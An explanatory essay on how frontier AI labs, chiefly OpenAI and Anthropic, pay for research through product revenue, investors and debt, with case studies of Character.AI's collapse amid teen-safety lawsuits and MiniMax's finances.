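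The number of Millennium Prize problems solved by AI has gone from zero to one, but any first solution would be a jump on that measure. A famous problem, like a ten-step task, stays unsolved until ability passes some high level, and is then solved all at once. Rival work on Navier–Stokes was also close behind. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Whoever is right about the credit, no single group had a secret that put it years ahead.

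Epoch's mathematics index is a better measure of the ability itself. Up to April 2026, it showed the same pattern as the general index, with a modest jump when reasoning models arrived and faster improvement afterwards.

By the standards of mathematics, though, at least one result of 2026 was a very large jump. The usual school method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, takes about n^3 operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. By 1990 it had fallen to 2.3755, and by 2024 only to 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

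Since 1990 the exponent had been falling by about 0.00012 a year, and at that rate the new method was about 980 years ahead of the trend. On a straight line from Strassen's result to the 2024 result, which falls by about 0.008 a year, the jump is about 13 years. Both figures meet AI Impacts' standard for a substantial jump, and the higher one easily meets its standard for a large jump. A gradual rise in AI's ability can evidently produce a sudden advance in a field where people had been making very slow progress. The trend can't continue in this case, because in November OpenAI also released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

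## How product revenue pays for AI research

OpenAI found its faster way to multiply matrices using models and chips that cost billions of dollars, only part of which came from customers. In the third quarter of 2026, investors covered slightly more than half of OpenAI's costs, while customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's. Sales can therefore pay for research on an enormous scale, but they have only recently begun to do so, and both companies must commit money to compute long before they know how much they will sell.

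### From no revenue plan to a revenue loop

In the spring of 2019, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, how the company would make money. Altman replied, "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." OpenAI had made investors only a soft promise that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. Brian Merchant recounts the exchange in a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

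In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with any profit beyond that going to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. This plan suited a company that expected to have nothing to sell until it reached its goal, because investors needed a large possible return to justify the high risk of losing their money. An investment that returns either 100 times the money or nothing is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 1%.

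Later investors accepted lower caps. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that by 2021 Altman was saying the cap was in single digits. OpenAI dropped the caps in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission.

OpenAI did not leave the question of how to make money to a future AI for long. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the point of licensing some of OpenAI's technology was to pay for its work on AGI. By October, Altman was saying that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

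In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the revenue loop as the company's basic business model in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). OpenAI pays for compute to develop a stronger model, which improves its products and attracts more users. It earns money from some of those users through subscriptions, usage charges and, more recently, advertising, and spends that money on more compute. Some of the new compute has to be used to answer customers' requests, so only the rest is available for research on the next model.

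Friar supports this account with three years of figures. She measures compute by the electrical power the data centres can draw, in gigawatts, and reports annualised revenue.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

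### Whether compute brings revenue or revenue brings compute

Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought faster growth. The figures are consistent with this claim but can't establish it, because any two quantities that triple every year will match equally well.

More compute should increase revenue, because a company can't sell answers that it lacks the chips to produce, and more compute for research should also give it better models. But revenue also increases compute, both by paying for it directly and by persuading investors to pay for more. The popularity of ChatGPT may also have raised both by attracting customers and investors. Friar says that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance. Its capacity in 2025 therefore depended partly on its earlier sales forecasts, and some of the match between compute and revenue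 may only mean that those forecasts were accurate.

Reports of shortages are better evidence that compute limits sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying the industry enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company with unmet demand can expect to sell more if it gets more chips.

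Anthropic's results show that revenue can also rise much faster than compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Two quarters later it was $2.08. A better product probably caused the increase. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, suggest that demand surged because coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The steady $10 billion per gigawatt in Friar's figures is therefore not a general rule.

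More compute does not guarantee more revenue. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier, although it was still building infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months is a short time, and OpenAI had cut its prices, so it may have been serving more customers for the same revenue. Compute seems to limit how much a company can sell, and adding more raises revenue only if enough people want the product.

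### A budget for research

Whether sales can pay for research depends on how much of them is left after other costs:

research money = revenue × (1 − serving share − overhead share) + outside capital

The serving share is the part of revenue that the company spends running its models for customers. The overhead share is the part it spends on selling, marketing and administration. Outside capital is money from investors, lenders or a parent company, including money raised in earlier years and spent now.

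Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue and spends 40% of it on serving its models and 15% on overhead. That leaves 45%, or $4.5 billion, for research. If the company wants to spend $10 billion on research, it needs another $5.5 billion from outside. Now suppose its research budget has to triple every year to keep up with rivals, to $30 billion and then $90 billion, while serving and overhead take the same shares of revenue.

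| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 10 | 30 | 90 | 130 |
| Outside capital if revenue triples each year | 5.5 | 16.5 | 49.5 | 71.5 |
| Outside capital if revenue doubles each year | 5.5 | 21 | 72 | 98.5 |
| Outside capital with no revenue | 10 | 30 | 90 | 130 |

Even if revenue triples every year, the company needs three times as much outside capital each year, because its research budget also triples and customers still cover only 45% of it. If revenue only doubles each year, their share falls to 30% in the second year and 20% in the third. To stop depending on investors, the company must either increase revenue faster than its research budget or spend less of each dollar of revenue on serving and overhead. If serving and overhead keep taking the same share of revenue, the company would need revenue of 200 in the third year to fund all its research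 itself.

A company with no revenue needs to raise 130 over three years, less than twice as much as one whose sales triple. The money from sales is therefore less decisive than one might expect, but sales also show investors that people will pay for the technology, which probably makes the rest of the money much easier to raise.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 provide actual figures for the budget. Zitron published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using documents that the Financial Times also verified. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

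| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 (72% of revenue) | 7.50 (57%) |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.02 (55%) | 7.30 (56%) |
| Left over for research | −0.97 | −1.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Most of the cost of revenue probably comes from running the models, which is also TechSpot's interpretation. OpenAI's revenue did not fully cover this cost and overhead in either year, so outside capital paid for all the research and some of the overhead.

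This result makes OpenAI look slightly worse than it should, because much of its marketing was meant to bring in future sales. Marketing and sales costs rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in a year. Excluding these costs, revenue would have contributed about $4 billion to research in 2025, roughly a fifth of the research budget. Even so, OpenAI paid Microsoft more that year ($17.2 billion, mostly for research and serving customers) than it received from all its customers.

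OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the quarter before. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out certain costs, still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss per dollar of sales fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but the amount OpenAI needed from investors kept growing, much as in the worked example.

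### Anthropic's accounts

Until recently, Anthropic was in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and costs of $9.7 billion, including $2.7 billion for serving customers and $4.1 billion for research compute. The revenue left after serving customers could have paid for less than half of the research compute, with nothing left for salaries.

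In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue therefore covered about 96% of the company's operating costs, including its research. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term agreements for compute and recording a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

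Anthropic made this change by increasing revenue much faster than costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, so revenue may not keep outgrowing costs.

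Anthropic's cash flow was also positive in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. That spending was low mainly because Anthropic paid to use chips and data centres that other companies had bought or built. Outside capital can therefore support a laboratory's research without appearing in its accounts as money raised.

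Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion, most of it for a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt.

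Lenders had little evidence that Anthropic could keep paying for five years, so Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped. Broadcom is a supplier and benefits when more of these chips are installed. Most of the $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's promise and ranks lower for repayment, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that slows the growth of compute. That seems right for early 2026, but the lenders agreed to these deals while sales were rising very fast.

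### Why the headline figures mislead

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about 80 times its operating loss. Most of the net loss was unrelated to the cost of research. In the first half of the year, a rise in the value of convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

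A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion, and the lender can exchange the debt for 1% of the company. If the company's value rises to $1 trillion, the lender's claim is worth $10 billion. The company records the $9 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody. The other shareholders do lose something, since they will own a smaller part of the company. But this charge takes no money out of the research budget, and it grows as investors become more optimistic. OpenAI recorded a similar charge of $41.55 billion in 2025.

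Annualised revenue overstates what a growing company has earned over a year, because it is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for OpenAI in 2025 is annualised, while the company received $13.07 billion over the whole year. For 2024 the two figures were $6 billion and $3.7 billion. The lower figure is the revenue available to pay for that year's research.

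When growth stops, the annualised figure shows it sooner than quarterly revenue does. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but sales rose during the quarter and reached an annual pace of $50 billion by the end of September. If that pace holds through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion. OpenAI could then report quarterly growth of 25% even though its sales had not risen since September.

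The two companies' revenues are also hard to compare. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) points out that both annualise recent sales in roughly similar ways but count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI would report $80 of revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. If they all kept 20%, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total by about 10%. That would not close the third-quarter gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion, and it would not affect profits.

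### Research compute and serving compute

A company can use the same chips to serve customers or run experiments, so it has to keep deciding how to divide them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving customers. Readers can use its figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare each company's spending per dollar of revenue.

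| Company | Period | Research compute per dollar of revenue | Serving compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.35 | $0.49 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $0.91 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $2.68 | $0.72 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $6.78 | $0.33 |

The cost of serving a model rises with use, but the cost of developing it is the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Research therefore takes a much larger share of revenue at a company with few sales. As a company grows, it can spend more on research than its rivals and still spend a smaller share of its revenue on it. This is the main reason to expect a revenue loop to favour companies that are already ahead.

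Research is easy to copy. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. A competitor that learns which methods worked can avoid much of this cost. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. A company that pays for a discovery may therefore have only a few months to charge a high price for it.

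Research spending is unlikely to become trivial as sales grow. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from the fact that a developer can improve a model's answers either by training it with more compute or by letting it use more compute for each answer. Suppose quality depends on the two amounts multiplied together, and the company needs them to multiply to 100. It could spend 50 on training and 2 on answers, for a total of 52, but spending 10 on each costs only 20. Under these conditions, spending about the same on both is cheapest, so the amount worth spending on training rises as the model is used more.

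If research compute stays equal to serving compute, a company that spends 40% of its revenue on serving and 15% on overhead would spend another 40% on research compute and have 5% left. A company that spends 60% on serving, as Anthropic did in 2025, would always need outside capital. The rule that the two are equal is only approximate, since it covers training and leaves out most experiments, but it suggests that a modest fall in serving costs can determine whether product revenue can pay for the research.

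### Fixed payments and uncertain sales

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion on compute and infrastructure, MarketWatch reports. It has to pay $69.8 billion of this within a year, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Tully examined seven of its contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount even if it doesn't need the capacity.

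Anthropic went public in November, raising $93.5 billion at $83 a share. This was the largest initial public offering on record, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Anthropic planned to sell about 97% of the shares itself, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so nearly all the money would go to the company rather than to earlier investors. It hardly needed the money to cover its current losses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion.

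These reserves could probably carry Anthropic through several years of flat sales, but not if it also ordered much more compute. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would receive about $288 billion over four and a quarter years, $160 billion less than it owes for compute. By Tully's figure, and with the proceeds of the share sale, Anthropic has a little over $210 billion to cover the difference. But its other costs have been running at roughly $20 billion a year, which would add $85 billion or more to the shortfall, so it would run out of money some time in 2030. This estimate is crude, because some of those costs are non-cash and Anthropic would surely cut others.

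OpenAI has less room for disappointing results. EconoTimes reports that the company's latest quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale to the first half of 2027 and is seeking no more than $20 billion of new capital before then, less than it had proposed in September. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last less than six months. Friar says that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears and keeps some flexibility in its contracts, which should help.

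Growth will have to slow eventually. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026. If it kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would equal the world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, and they think coding agents may have caused a one-time burst of growth that could fade quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth has already fallen from 144% to about 47%. Even at that lower rate, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

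### What a slowdown would do to research

A shortfall in revenue might at first give researchers more compute. If customers make fewer requests than expected, the company still has to pay for the chips it ordered, and it can use the idle ones for experiments. But if revenue falls short because of a price war, customers may use the models as much as ever while paying less. The chips then stay in use, and research loses funding without gaining compute.

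After a year or two, both kinds of shortfall would reduce how much new compute a company could order. Existing chips would still be available. If Anthropic stopped paying for the Google chips, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, and another developer might get them cheaply, so trouble at one laboratory could help its rivals. An industry-wide slowdown would be more serious because it would reduce the number of new chips and data centres. The finances of the large technology companies that supply much of this capacity are also stretched. Epoch AI projected in June that, by the third quarter of 2026, five of them would together be spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

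How much a slowdown might delay general AI depends on how much progress comes from compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The two estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier were 2.1-fold and sixfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI requires 1,000 times the effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) that developers have now.

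| Growth of compute | Time needed if methods improve 2.1-fold a year | Time needed if methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Twofold a year | 4.8 years | 2.8 years |
| None | 9.3 years | 3.9 years |

If methods improve quickly on their own, halving the growth of compute causes a delay of only about seven months. If they improve slowly, the delay is a year and a half, or six years if growth stops completely. The table probably understates the delay, because its estimates are based on the assumption that methods would keep improving at the same rate even with less compute for experiments and smaller training runs.

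People who think a decisive idea is missing put less weight on the total amount of compute. A shortage of money might not stop anyone from having the idea, but it could delay the large, expensive tests needed to show that it works.

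## Consumer products as a source of research money

Consumers could fund a long research programme because there are so many of them. A company that collected $10 a month from a billion people would have $120 billion a year and would not depend on any one customer or investor. ChatGPT has a billion users, but more than nine in ten pay nothing, and most of OpenAI's recent growth has come from businesses.

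### What a billion users are worth

The money that a consumer product can contribute depends on a few quantities:

contribution = (users × share who pay × price) + (free users × advertising per free user) − (free users × cost of serving each one)

The company also has to serve its subscribers, so research gets less than this.

孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in the third quarter of 2026, of whom about 8.5% paid. The number of paying users rose by about 22 million during the quarter to nearly 100 million, so the average was around 89 million. Consumers supplied about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue that quarter. Advertising was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, or about $0.25 billion a quarter. That leaves roughly $4.75 billion from subscriptions, or about $18 a month for each paying user.

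OpenAI's published figures don't show what a free user costs, so the table tries two guesses.

| | Calculation | Amount for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 89 million payers × $17.80 × 3 months | $4.75 billion |
| Advertising | 1.1 billion free users × 23 cents | $0.25 billion |
| Consumer revenue | | $5.0 billion |
| Left if a free user costs 25 cents a month | $5.0 billion − $0.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
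| Left if a free user costs $1 a month | $5.0 billion − $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

OpenAI's revenue plus the adjusted loss that Dina reports gives costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter. Consumer revenue would have covered 24% of that if free users had cost nothing. With the table's two guesses for the cost of free users, the share falls to 20% or 8%.

Consumer revenue grew by 20% in the quarter, a rate that would double it in a year. This is very fast for a product that about one person in seven already uses every week. But by Friar's figures, OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025. If both rates continued, consumers would pay for a shrinking share of that computing power unless it became much cheaper.

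### More subscribers, lower prices

In October 2024 Sarah Friar told Bloomberg that consumers supplied about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, and that 5% to 6% of ChatGPT's users paid. The paying share had hardly changed by February 2026, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. Since then, the number of paying users has roughly doubled while the total number of users has grown by a third. Most of the increase in paying users therefore came from persuading a larger share of users to pay.

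The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's February figure left out 9 million people with business accounts and the autumn figure may include such accounts. If it does, the share of users who pay rose from about 6.6% to 8.5%, and consumers who pay spend somewhat more than $18 on average.

Cheaper plans probably explain part of the growth. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, and in January 2026 OpenAI began selling a more limited plan called Go worldwide, at $8 in the US. In the third quarter, paying users rose by about 28% but consumer revenue rose by only 20%, which suggests that the average payment fell by about 6%. This estimate is rough because people who join in September pay for only a few weeks of the quarter.

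A lower average payment per subscriber is not a problem if most Go subscribers would otherwise have paid nothing. At August's rate, a free user brought in about 90 cents a year in advertising, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year at the US price. OpenAI loses money on the plan only if too many Plus subscribers switch to it.

Another drawback of a flat monthly price is that the heaviest users cost the most to serve but pay the same as everyone else on their plan. OpenAI therefore limits usage. It mistakenly set the limits too high when it launched GPT-6.2 in November. After correcting the error, it told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster with the Astra model and 25% faster with the cheaper Sol, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Heavy users may now have to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan. This lets OpenAI raise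 its effective price without changing the advertised one, but subscribers can cancel at the end of any month.

### Advertising to everyone else

In October 2024, Sam Altman still said he personally disliked advertising, as Knobloch notes in *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. In December 2025 he postponed work on adverts so OpenAI could concentrate on its competitors, but by mid-January the company had announced a test. In February 2026 it began showing adverts to free users and Go subscribers in the US. OpenAI has said that it labels the adverts and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't see private conversations, according to 杨 (2026) in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*.

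Early results from ChatGPT advertising were mixed. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. In late August, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that the adverts weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers.

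Friar said in early December that annualised revenue from ChatGPT ads had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak, so $2 billion is the safer one to use.

$2 billion spread over 1.1 billion free users is about $1.80 per user a year. At $25 per thousand ad views, that takes only 73 views per user a year, or one or two a week, so OpenAI could show many more ads. A subscriber paying $18 a month still brings in about as much as 120 free users.

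Stan asks whether ChatGPT's advertising could reach $100 billion a year by 2030. With two billion free users, that would require $50 a year from each, or five or six advert views a day at the June price. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns about that much from each of its daily users, so the target isn't absurd. But Meta took many years to reach that level, and its users spend much of their time scrolling through feeds that contain adverts.

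A more modest hope is that adverts will cover the cost of the free service. At $2 billion a year, they bring in about 15 cents per free user per month. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, or about 110 each per month. If free users send as many today, adverts cover the service as long as the average reply costs less than about 0.14 cents. That seems possible for a short answer from a small model, but not for a long answer from a model that reasons for several minutes. OpenAI may be able to stop losing money on free users fairly soon without earning enough from them to pay for research.

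### Why businesses overtook consumers

OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, while its consumer revenue grew 20%. Together with the company's reported totals for both quarters, these growth rates imply that it earned about $4.2 billion from consumers and $2.5 billion from businesses in the second quarter, then about $5 billion from each in the third.

Business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, sooner than the company had projected, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar described business and consumer revenue as equal. By either account, consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue has fallen from three-quarters to about half in two years.

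Friar credited coding and security products, along with AI agents that work inside companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also mentions large price cuts. 孙's report says that OpenAI put more resources into its coding tool, Codex, while dropping projects such as its video app.

Part of the consumer half may also be workplace demand. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of messages on consumer plans had nothing to do with work, but over a quarter did. People who buy ChatGPT Plus to write reports for their employer count as consumers, although they pay for much the same reason a company does.

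Anthropic has relied on business customers from the start. It earns most of its revenue from usage fees, usually based on the number of tokens in requests and answers, and a smaller share from subscriptions. Its filing for a share sale describes no advertising product and gives no sign that it plans one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Anthropic made fun of OpenAI's adverts in its first Super Bowl campaign.

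Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly $17 billion, more than three times the revenue of OpenAI's whole consumer business, although Anthropic had a far smaller audience. The two companies count some sales differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

Households compare the price of an AI subscription with their other subscriptions, and $20 a month is already a lot, while employers compare it with wages. If a programmer costs $10,000 a month and an AI agent makes that programmer 10% more productive, the employer could pay up to $1,000 a month for the agent without losing money. That is as much as 50 people pay for ChatGPT Plus. As models become able to do more of the job, the amount an employer could pay rises, while household budgets stay about the same.

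Consumer money mattered a great deal early on. It supplied most of OpenAI's revenue until mid-2026, while companies were unsure what to do with AI, and ChatGPT's popularity helped attract investors. But consumers are not the main source of customer revenue for AI research today, and Anthropic's growth shows that a company can reach the frontier without consumer money.

### Character.AI

Character.AI was an unusually clear test of whether a consumer product could pay for general AI research. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, but Google would not release it. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI, hoping to build general AI. Its first product let people talk to characters such as a fictional hero, a historical figure or a supportive friend.

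Shazeer gave a sensible commercial reason for starting with entertainment. In a 2023 interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because it must not give false information, whereas an AI friend could launch quickly because making things up is part of the fun. Character.AI would thus follow the gradual path, selling something that unreliable models already did well while it improved them.

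The company raised $150 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and said that active users spent over two hours a day on its product. Its engineers wrote in June 2024 that they had cut serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022, and were handling about a fifth as many requests per second as Google Search.

In August 2024, Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers returned to Google, which also licensed Character.AI's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the deal at $2.7 billion, much of which went to buying out Character.AI's investors. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff, but said it would rely more on other companies' models. Karandeep Anand, who later became chief executive, told Wired in 2025 that the company had given up its founders' aim of building AGI because competing to build it now required hundreds of billions of dollars.

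Two months after the Google deal, Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit over a death, suing Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of the characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the product to create this kind of dependence and had failed to protect children from sexual conversations or respond properly when her son talked about suicide. Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

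Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was about 1% of the reported value of the Google deal. Character.AI says the service will continue and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

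The plan to fund general AI had ended by August 2024, before anyone sued over a death, so the lawsuits were not the cause. The app brought in too little money. In 2025 Anand told CNBC that it had about 20 million monthly users and revenue at a pace of more than $30 million a year, or around $1.50 per user a year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. At $1.50 each, Character.AI would have needed over three billion users to match that, even if serving them had cost nothing.

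Character.AI failed as a product because it wasn't safe for some of the people who liked it most. When Shazeer argued for entertainment, he assumed that a chatbot's mistakes would be harmless if nobody relied on it for facts. But lonely teenagers could rely on a character in other ways, and a model that can plausibly continue any story can continue a very dangerous one. A safer Character.AI might have avoided the lawsuits and still be in business, but it would have been no closer to paying for general AI. With much more money, it could have kept training its own models, but young users would still have been in danger unless it spent some of that money on protecting them.

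The plan worked fairly well for the founders personally. The app attracted users and investors, which gave them something to sell, and Shazeer later helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models. Google's existing business then funded the research instead of the app's users.

### MiniMax

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has kept both its consumer apps and its model research. It makes Talkie, a character app much like Character.AI's, along with a Chinese version called Xingye and a video generator called Hailuo. It also trains its own language models, releases many of them openly, and sells developers access to them.

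MiniMax's consumer products had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, according to the prospectus for its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong. Of these, 1.77 million (6.4%) paid, a share not far below ChatGPT's, but they paid less than ChatGPT's subscribers. The apps brought in $38 million over the nine months, which is at most about $2.40 a month from each paying user, since some of the money may have come from advertising.

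Consumers supplied most of MiniMax's revenue but very little of what was left after the direct costs of providing the products.

| January to September 2025 | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | $38.0 million | 4.7% | $1.8 million |
| Developers and businesses | $15.4 million | 69.4% | $10.7 million |
| Total | $53.4 million | 23.3% | $12.5 million |

MiniMax spent $180 million on research and development in the same period. Before marketing costs, its total gross profit would have covered about 7% of this, and the gross profit from its apps about 1%. Investors paid for almost all the rest. These figures come from a young company and are more than a year old, so the margins may well have improved. The apps contributed very little to research directly, but they gave MiniMax a growing business to show investors before it listed.

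### What consumers reward

A deeper objection to consumer funding is that it may pay for the wrong kind of progress. An app funded by adverts earns more when people spend longer on it, and a companion app keeps its subscribers by being pleasant to talk to. Neither has much need for a model that can prove theorems or run a laboratory. If a cheap model can already answer most people's everyday questions, a company that serves only those people has little commercial reason to train a much better one, and would do better to work on voice, memory and personality.

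Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026 to explain why it would keep adverts out of Claude. It wrote that the most useful conversation may be a short one, which is a problem for a company that earns money from users' attention. OpenAI's third-quarter results are also consistent with the objection. OpenAI had strong new models to sell, and businesses doubled their spending while consumers increased theirs by a fifth.

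The objection fits Character.AI better than ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. People who pay for that kind of practical help want accurate answers, and a model that gives better advice on tax, cooking and homework is somewhat more general. Subscriptions also weaken the incentive to waste people's time, since each extra hour of use costs the company money and brings in no extra revenue.

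Defenders of consumer products also argue that mass use has benefits besides revenue. A billion people try things that no test designer would think of, so developers quickly learn where a model fails. Users' ratings and corrections can become training data. A large audience spreads the cost of developing a model over more customers and gives a company practice at running models cheaply.

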